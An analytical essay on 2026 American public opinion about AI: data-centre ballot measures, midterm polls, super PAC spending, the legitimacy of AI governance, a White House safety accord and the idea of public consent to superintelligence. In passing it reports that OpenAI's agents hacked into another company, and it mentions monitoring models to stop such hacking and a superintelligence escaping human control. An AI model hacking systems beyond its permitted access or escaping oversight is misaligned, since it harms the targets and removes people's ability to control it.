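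| NBC News exit poll, election | Importance of AI and data centres to their vote | 23% crucial; 33% a major factor |

The last three rows come from *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026), an analysis by the creator of a website that tracked local votes on data centres. The results are compatible because voters can name only one most important issue but can call any number of issues crucial. In the NBC poll, 90% said government corruption was a crucial or major factor, and 89% said the same of the cost of living. The war in Iran (74%) and immigration enforcement (73%) also came well ahead of AI and data centres.

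TrueDot.ai tested how much of this apparent influence came from how the question was asked. It randomly split its sample of 1,952 registered voters in two and asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote; 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only the 33% who said yes were then asked how much.

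The margin of error on the difference is about 4.3 points before weighting, so chance can't explain a gap of 24 points. The first question assumed some influence, while the second gave people an easy way to say there was none. OpenAI paid for the poll and had an interest in a low figure, but random assignment makes the two halves of the sample comparable. NBC's question resembled the first version and got almost the same result, 56%. NBC's figure would have been about 32% if the filter had reduced it by the same proportion.

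State results give another reason to doubt that 56% of voters weighed up data centres before choosing a candidate. In Ohio, data centres were the subject of Senate campaign advertisements and 21 local measures. If voters were describing the campaign's influence, the share calling AI and data centres a crucial or major factor should have been unusually high there. It was 55%, compared with 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi. Many people may simply have been telling the pollster that they disliked data centres.

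Voters can fear AI even if they rank it low among political issues, but a politician who read only polls about AI would greatly overestimate how many votes the issue could change.

### Local votes on data centres

By Lundry's count, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures about data centres on 3 November. The side favouring restriction won 46 of them and received 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. Other counts are lower. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, found 41 measures. The counts may differ because trackers combine or exclude different votes. Lundry, for example, counted four rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio, separately. In both counts, restriction lost only once.

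These results match the NBC, AP and CBS exit polls, in which about three-quarters of voters said they would oppose a data centre in their community. A similar share voted to block one when they had the power to do so. The match is partly luck, because the measures tended to reach the ballot where residents were already angry or had a project to fight. Even so, the votes show that opposition to data centres is more than an answer people give to please a pollster.

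The margin depended on what voters had to decide:

| Type of measure | Number | Average share for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory votes on whether to allow data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on specific projects | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Temporary bans and pauses | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| General rules, such as a public vote on large developments | 5 | 51% |

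The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, set conditions for developers seeking tax breaks and passed with 87% of the vote. Lundry concludes that people vote against a data centre they can picture but are much less sure about a procedure. The one defeat for restriction, in Harwood, North Dakota, fits this explanation. Roughly three in four of the 430 voters there rejected a proposal to require an outside review and a public hearing before large industrial projects could go ahead. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) describes this as a vote in favour of data centres, but the voters may only have wanted less red tape for industry.

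### Whether a vote against a data centre is a vote against AI

A data centre can raise electricity prices, use scarce water and make noise, so people who like chatbots may still oppose having a data centre nearby. In a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters, 40% supported data centres nationally and 40% opposed them, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. The higher opposition closer to home probably reflects concern about local effects, since someone who objected mainly to AI would have little reason to care where a data centre was built.

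When TrueDot.ai asked voters what worried them about data centres, 23% chose higher electricity bills, 15% harm from AI, 15% strain on the power grid and 13% water use. In August 2026, other researchers asked 1,000 American adults to explain their opposition in their own words. Their Talking Points Memo article, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), reports that 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% distrust of AI or its industry, and 10% the cost of utilities.

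The surveys differ on how much electricity bills matter. Lundry calls the midterms an "affordability election", and WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) also puts energy costs first among Ohioans' reasons. But bills came fourth when people had to think of a reason themselves. About one person in seven gave AI as a reason in both surveys, although only one was funded by an AI company.

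That share is too small to explain the landslides. Suppose that 15% of those who voted for restriction did so only because of AI. If they had voted the other way, restriction would have won 62% of the vote instead of 73%. Most of the measures would therefore probably have passed even if nobody had minded AI.

However, people's stated reasons may understate AI's role. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to one. Someone who dislikes AI may object more to a noisy data centre than to an equally noisy hospital, but mention only the noise. Wilmington's voters may also have been concerned about more than their bills. About 80% of them voted to overturn the rezonings, even though the developer's deal had reportedly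 collapsed months earlier. They may have wanted to keep out the next developer or punish the council that had approved the land. In TrueDot.ai's poll, 28% said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, while 23% cited the data centres themselves.

None of this tests the polls on superintelligence. The local measures decided what companies could build on a particular site, and a company can train the same model in another state. Nobody voted on how powerful AI should become or how fast companies should develop it.

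### The races for Congress and governor

Before the election, several writers said that attitudes to AI might affect it. Johnson (2026), in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, pointed to voters' distrust of AI leaders' judgement. Mousicos suggested that fears about AI could influence the result. Both described only what could happen, so almost any outcome would fit their claims.

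Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and some of their best-known winners had campaigned against data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him by 50% to 45%. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised to halt new data centres and unseated Governor Greg Abbott. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin, 2026) reports that Abbott had also turned against data centres before the election and announced a pause in permits. Voters who opposed data centres could therefore have chosen either candidate, although Hinojosa argued that Abbott's pause existed in name only.

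These races can't show how much AI affected the results, because Democrats did well across the country and voters had many reasons to punish the president's party. A fairer test would compare the swing in races where candidates fought over AI with the swing in similar races where they didn't. If the swings were about the same, the advertisements probably made little difference.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication were AI boosters. Newsweek had rated each member of Congress on a scale from AI skeptic to AI booster. The article concludes that the members most in favour of AI were the likeliest to lose, but it doesn't give the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats, which is needed to support that conclusion. If 85% of all House Republicans were boosters, a random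 15 would include about 13 boosters on average.

The August survey provides better evidence. Among people who opposed local data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. The link remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographic traits. It could still run the other way, since some Democrats may have come to oppose data centres because they heard their candidates attack them. The survey also measured voting intentions in August, months before most respondents voted.

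In the CBS exit poll, 62% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community. Most of them still voted for Republican candidates, even though the party's president strongly supported data centres. Their opposition was too weak to outweigh party loyalty.

Advocacy groups have drawn stronger conclusions. Climate Power, a climate advocacy group, said a Hart Research exit poll showed Democrats with a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026). A party can have the more popular position on an issue without gaining many votes from it, particularly if few voters consider that issue the most important.

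The results therefore fit a modest version of the pre-election claims, that dislike of AI and data centres helped Democrats a little in a year when they were already ahead. The available exit-poll figures cover only data centres and AI's effect on society, so they can't show whether distrust of the people who run AI companies changed anyone's vote.

### What the AI industry's money bought

Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future, funded by technology investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal rules. Public First wants stricter rules, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

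NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and 41 of its 48 candidates (85%) won, with two races still undecided. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates (59%) won. These win rates don't show which position on AI voters preferred, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won without its help.

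The most expensive contest between the networks was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law, lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him, compared with the $8 million Leading the Future spent against him. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado, both won seats in Congress with Public First's support. All three races involved many issues besides AI, so Bores's loss doesn't show that New York Democrats rejected AI regulation.

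How the networks spent their money may be more informative than how many of their candidates won. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) analysed federal records shortly before the election and found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge and the experts he quotes think the industry had realised how unpopular AI was. People who spend millions on elections have a strong incentive to judge public opinion correctly, so if the networks avoided those races for this reason, that would support the polls. But money also has more effect in a primary, because fewer people vote and the winner in a safe seat usually reaches Congress.

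In one late exception, a committee linked to Leading the Future spent more than $4 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Industry support may have hurt Graham by making the nickname more convincing, or the committee may have backed her because she was already at risk of losing.

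### Petitions, recalls and boycotts

Petitions and protests attract the people who care most, so even an accurate count of participants can't show what everyone else thinks. In Wilmington, however, residents collected enough signatures to put the four rezonings on the ballot, and about four in five voters sided with the petitioners. On this subject, at least, the people who signed were fairly typical of the town's voters.

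Voters in two Ohio cities also removed officials who had supported data centres. In Piqua, at least 70% voted to recall each of three city commissioners, and in Urbana 73% voted to recall the mayor. Voting to remove an official is a stronger act than telling a pollster you disapprove, though some voters may have had other complaints. A group called Conserve Ohio is now collecting signatures for a state constitutional amendment banning large data centres. If it reaches the ballot, pollsters could compare their figures with a statewide vote.

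A boycott is harder to measure because people can stop using a product without telling anyone why. NORC's surveys show no sign of a mass refusal to use AI, since the share of respondents who never used it in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38% during 2025. A boycott of a single company could have happened without changing that share, because customers who left OpenAI for Google would still count as users. NORC's figures also end before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked into another company. To detect a boycott after that, researchers would need the number of cancelled accounts at each company and the customers' reasons for leaving.

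## How public concern affects the legitimacy of AI governance

Most Americans want rules for AI companies, but few trust either the companies or the government that would write the rules. Whether they would accept the decisions of whoever governs AI depends on perceived legitimacy, which is the belief that those in charge have the right to decide.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) defines legitimacy as recognition, meaning that an audience judges that someone is using power rightfully. Polls can measure this judgment, but whether the power is actually rightful is a separate, normative question. A government could win support for a bad AI law by misleading voters, and voters could reject a fair one. Erman and Furendal (2024) address the normative question in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*. They argue that debates about AI governance concentrate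 on good and bad outcomes and risk overlooking procedure. If they are right, a company that built a safe superintelligence would still have to explain who gave it the right to do so.

### Input, output and throughput

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy in democratic government. Input legitimacy comes from citizens' influence on a decision, and output legitimacy from how well the decision solves their problems. Vivien Schmidt, who studies the European Union, later added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the decision-making process itself.

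Suppose a country sets up an agency to license powerful AI models. Its input legitimacy depends on whom the government consulted about the rules, such as whether it heard only from AI companies or also from workers and the public. Its output legitimacy depends on whether it prevents harm, for example by stopping the release of a model that can break into hospital computers. Its throughput legitimacy depends on whether it applies the same tests to every company, publishes its reasons and hears appeals. An agency can have one kind of legitimacy without the others, because it might prevent every disaster while working in secret, or enforce rules that don't work even though the public was widely consulted.

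People seem to judge these qualities separately. In an experiment reported in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020), participants judged EU budget decisions made by politicians alone, by an AI system alone or by both together. Compared with politicians alone, they rated input legitimacy 0.49 points lower for the AI system and 0.26 points lower for the combination. They rated throughput legitimacy 0.35 points lower for the AI system, but their rating for the combination was within 0.07 points of that for politicians alone. Participants apparently thought the combined process was about as sound but gave citizens less of a voice. The experiment was about using AI to govern, which is different from governing AI companies.

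Lünich and Starke (2026), in *The public legitimacy of artificial intelligence governance*, reviewed surveys from several countries using the same three categories. They found that perceived legitimacy depends on transparency, fairness, accountability, performance and who gains or loses. Most American polls on AI cover little of this. They include questions about who should make the rules and how strict the rules should be, but rarely about whether people would accept a decision they disliked.

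### Whom people want in charge

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. International scientific organizations came first, ahead of national regulators and independent scientific organizations. The companies developing the technology came fourth. In Anthropic's survey, respondents similarly trusted independent experts far more than they trusted governments or companies.

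The companies ranked only fourth, and even that may overstate how much people trust them. Respondents who scored low on the survey's knowledge test ranked the companies first, and some of these respondents may have answered carelessly. High scorers preferred the two kinds of scientific organization, but about a quarter of them trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, compared with a fifth of all respondents. Respondents were also choosing an ideal, since no international scientific organization has the power to stop an AI company.

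Governments do have that power, and 71% of respondents in Anthropic's survey wanted government involved in the development and regulation of AI, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. But "involved" could mean anything from funding research to banning a product. When the survey asked about eight specific areas, a majority wanted more than a minimal government role in only two, privacy (56%) and child safety (52%). Liability for harm was close behind at 49%.

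Respondents also chose up to three measures they thought would best ensure that AI serves humanity. The most common choice was holding companies legally liable for harm (47%), followed by putting safety before growth (44%). Fewer chose independent watchdogs with real power (29%) or slowing development (27%). These shares don't show how many people support each measure, because someone who wanted all four could choose only three.

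The Quinnipiac University Poll asked about one measure at a time and found much higher support. In September 2026, 86% wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. The question included this trade-off, which makes the result more convincing than support for safety in the abstract. But the question left out who would write the standards and what would happen to a company that failed to meet them.

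### Wanting rules from a government they distrust

Many people who want the government to act on AI don't trust it with the technology. Three surveys each asked their respondents about both government action and trust, including a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters reported in CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.

| Survey | Wanting government action | Trust in government on AI |
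|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Nov–Dec 2025 | 71% want government involved | 20% trust the federal government to make decisions about AI; 19% trust state and local government |
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times, Sept 2026 | About 80% call keeping AI under human control a highly important task for government | About 40% trust neither main party on AI |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in CNA, 30 Sept–5 Oct 2026 | 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans support stricter regulation | 57% say the administration hasn't taken AI's risks seriously enough; 54% say the same of Congress |

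In Anthropic's survey, 71% of respondents wanted government involved, but at most 39% said they trusted the federal government or state and local government to make decisions about AI, even if no one trusted both. At least 32% therefore wanted government involved without saying that they trusted any level of American government to make those decisions.

Some people distrust the government because they expect it to do too little, so they can consistently demand more from it. In a 2025 survey covering all 50 states, reported by Stanford HAI, 41% expected federal regulation of AI not to go far enough, and 27% expected it to go too far.

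Others may distrust the people in office but not the institution. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI. Some of them might still support a law that can outlast a president, or an agency with members from both parties. MediaPost's *Poll: Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. The word "bipartisan" probably raised that figure, given how many people trust neither party.

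Mayer and colleagues pointed out that the threat of punishment can also take the place of trust, which may explain why legal liability is popular. A family harmed by an AI product could sue its maker without relying on the company's good intentions or waiting for a regulator to notice the problem, although the family would have to trust the courts.

Support for creating a regulator doesn't show that people will accept its decisions. A voter who demanded safety tests may still distrust the agency and not believe it when it announces that a model has passed.

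### An experiment on who regulates

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. This method can show how people weigh one feature of regulation against another, which polls on a single proposal can't. In December 2025, political scientists showed 14,239 adults in seven countries pairs of proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed either to promote innovation or to protect people's safety, gave authority either to governments or to technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Participants considered proposals for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, after reading about the benefits and risks of each.

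Safety mattered most to participants, who chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. They favored governments over firms, and international over national regulation, by only about three points each.

These gaps look smaller than the underlying preferences because both proposals in a pair often had the same feature. If the researchers drew the features independently, half the pairs would have matched on any one of them. When the two proposals did differ, participants would have chosen safety over innovation by about 62% to 38%, and governments over firms by about 53% to 47%. Even so, the preference for governments was weak, and it didn't appear in every country:

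| Country | Safety or innovation | Governments or firms | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | No clear preference | Governments | National |
| Germany | Safety | Governments | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Governments | International |
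| United States | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |

Participants did not reject self-regulation outright. Proposals giving authority to firms still averaged above the midpoint on a scale from 1 to 7, and in the workplace participants had no clear preference between firms and governments. This may conflict less than it seems to with polls in which almost nobody trusts AI companies, because the federal government was only five points ahead of the companies in Anthropic's survey. The experiment did not include independent experts and scientific organizations, the clear favourites in American polls, so it can't show how much independent oversight would add to a proposal's appeal.

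The preference for safety over innovation may also depend on how researchers describe the alternatives. YouGov's *Where do Europeans stand on artificial intelligence?* reports that 55% to 73% of people in seven EU countries thought effective regulation was more important than encouraging development. But Stanford HAI reports an international survey by Ipsos and Google in which 58% prioritized advancing science and medicine through AI, while 41% preferred using regulation to protect industries, and protecting industries from competition is much less appealing than protecting people from harm.

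The researchers argue that people are more likely to trust and comply with rules that match their preferences, and that the American approach, which emphasizes innovation and the market, risks public resistance. This is plausible, but the experiment measured which proposals people prefer, not whether they would obey or resist a rule they had voted against.

### Whether fear lowers acceptance

The conjoint experiment varied the regulations, not people's fears. It therefore can't test the common assumption that people who fear an AI monopoly, or the loss of human control over AI, will be less willing to accept AI governance. Participants who thought AI was risky had a stronger preference for safety, but they may also differ from other participants in many ways.

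The most detailed correlations come from *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, which analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans. Its measure of perceived risk combines four questions, on human extinction and on harm to the respondent, the country and future generations. People who perceived more risk tended to want more governance of AI, with correlations of 0.60 with support for slowing AI development and 0.64 with support for bans on advanced AI.

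People who perceive more risk also tend to have less trust in governments and the AI industry. Perceived risk correlated at −0.31 with trust in governments and at −0.39 with trust in the AI industry. These links are modest. Squaring −0.31 gives about 0.10, so differences in trust in governments account for about a tenth of the variation in perceived risk. None of the questions mentioned monopoly, so the survey doesn't measure fear of it.

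Some of the correlation between perceived risk and support for bans may come from acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, since both measures consist entirely of agree-or-disagree statements. The measure of support for slowing development is less vulnerable because one of its three statements is worded against regulation.

The researchers also report that people with more trust in government were more supportive of slowing and banning AI, but only after adjusting for trust in companies and in AI itself. Before the adjustment, their three-question measure of trust in government had almost no correlation with support for either policy (−0.05 and −0.01). People who trust the government also tend to trust companies, and trust in companies goes with less support for restrictions, so the two tendencies roughly cancel out. In addition, two of the three questions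 asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which someone could believe without trusting them to do it well.

The conjoint study's survey found no significant link between support for regulating AI and trust in either government or technology firms. It covered seven countries and asked about regulation in general, whereas the American survey asked about slowdowns and bans. Trust may matter more to people's support for drastic policies.

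The correlation between fear of AI and distrust of government does not show which came first. Someone who lost faith in Congress during a financial crisis may think AI is dangerous because they expect nobody to control it. Reading about AI agents hacking a company may also cause people to lose faith in Congress because it did nothing. General pessimism could produce both. Interviewing the same people several times would show whether fear or distrust tends to change first.

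In the closest experiment, by Hou and colleagues, participants had less confidence in safety testing after reading articles about AI's dangers. This suggests that fear can weaken belief in one part of governance, but the study had no control group. A stronger experiment would randomly assign people to read about an AI monopoly, a loss of control or an unrelated subject, then ask whether they would accept a regulator's decision to approve a powerful model. If the warnings made people demand a regulator but reject its approval of the model, fear would be both increasing support for governance and reducing its perceived legitimacy.

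### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement on AI safety. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) describes its standards as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), from a conservative outlet, quotes its main provisions. Each company agreed to:

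- monitor its models for dangerous abilities and prevent them from hacking other systems
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and ensure that problems are fixed

The accord has little input legitimacy. The president who signed it was elected, but Congress did not vote on it, and the other signatories run the companies it is meant to restrain. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a deal under which companies press ahead and police themselves.

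The outside auditor could improve throughput legitimacy, particularly if it published its findings. But under the four provisions, each auditor reports to the board of the company it audits, and the companies will meet to set standards among themselves. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends giving the public reasons for decisions and a real opportunity to contest them, but none of the four provisions does either.

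Output legitimacy will depend on whether the controls prevent incidents like the hacking by OpenAI's agents that summer. A voluntary agreement can take effect sooner than a law, and the signatories accepted that it might make sense to write its provisions into law later. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, defended the accord as a step forward but not the last one, according to The National's *Trump, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk try to calm voter fears* (2026). But CNA reports that the accord specifies no consequences for companies that don't comply.

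Quinnipiac's finding that 86% of Americans want independent safety standards is better evidence of support for a law than for the accord, though supporters could cite it because the accord provides for independent auditors. Quinnipiac asked about *requiring* companies to meet standards, and the accord requires nothing by law. Its standards are also not independent.

Polls taken soon after the accord reflect the political mood more than opinion of the accord. All the interviews for the Reuters/Ipsos poll took place after the signing, and most voters still thought the administration wasn't taking AI's risks seriously enough. Without results from the same question a week earlier, we can't tell whether the accord changed their minds. The Pulse of NH reports that in October 57% of Americans called AI bad for society, but people could say that whatever they thought of the accord.

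Zuckerberg also wrote that the accord should give people more confidence in the companies' technology. Quinnipiac could test a related prediction, that the accord will raise trust in AI leaders, by repeating its September question. It finished those interviews two days before the signing, so the 24% would serve as a baseline, although other news would also affect the result. An experiment could isolate the effect of compulsory compliance by describing the accord to everyone but telling half the sample that compliance was voluntary and half that it was compulsory.

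### Measuring "strong public buy-in"

Unlike the accord, which requires nothing of the public, a statement organized by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 would give the public a veto. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, the statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry and Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser. The article discloses that the institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.

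The statement doesn't define strong buy-in, and the institute's own survey shows how much the definition matters. If scientists agreed that superhuman AI was safe and controllable, the half of respondents who would accept it under some conditions might all support it. Adding everyone in the "ambiguous" group would bring support to 66%. That might count as strong buy-in if a simple majority were enough, but a 75% threshold would let the 30% who said they would never accept the technology block it.

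Whoever ran the test would need to fix the threshold and the question in advance, preferably with the agreement of both supporters and opponents of superintelligence. Otherwise each side could choose the wording that favoured it. The question would have to name the system, its developer and the safeguards, and include an easy way to say "I don't know", so that people without an opinion are not counted as consenting.

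Sampling error would be the easiest problem to handle. If the threshold were 60%, a simple random sample of 1,000 people would have to show at least 63% support to make chance an unlikely explanation. Bias could easily exceed that three-point margin, so careful researchers would use several probability samples. They would also question the same people again some months later, to check whether their views had settled, and compare their answers with those of participants in a deliberative poll. Companies would have a strong incentive to advertise before the test, so a single favourable result should count for little.

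It is still unclear which public has to agree. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, and a superintelligence that escaped control would affect people in other countries too. But a worldwide poll would have the same translation and response-style problems that make trust scores hard to compare between countries, and some governments would not let people answer freely.

### Whether majorities bind developers

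The case for letting a majority bind developers starts from who bears the risk. People who dislike a chatbot can refuse to use it, but nobody can opt out of a superintelligence that might escape human control. The companies' investors and customers have not agreed to that risk on everyone else's behalf. *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy* (Erman and Furendal, 2026) treats who should have a say as a central question of AI governance. If the people whose lives are at stake should have a say, developers need more than the lack of a legal ban to justify what they build.

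One argument against treating polls as a mandate is that respondents don't have to weigh a ban against the medical research it might delay, or take responsibility if another country builds the technology first. Their answers also change with the wording, and a majority can be wrong about the facts. Few voters named AI as their main issue in the 2026 elections. Democracies normally make binding decisions through legislatures, which can hear evidence and negotiate, and through courts, which protect minorities.

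Campaigners who claim a mandate also disagree about what the public has asked for. The Future of Life Institute released its survey alongside a call to prohibit superintelligence. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* argues that public opinion provides a "constructive mandate" for rules and that a total ban on AI would be bad politics. Such a ban would go much further than a ban on superintelligence, so the two positions are not direct opposites. Polls can inform the choice between rules and a prohibition, but it remains a political decision.

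A poll can show a lack of public consent more easily than it can show consent. The 16% support for developing superhuman AI under current conditions is too far below a majority for sampling error or the usual bias of an online panel to plausibly explain the gap. Developers can fairly argue that Americans have not voted for a ban, but they can't claim that the public has agreed to let them build superintelligence now.
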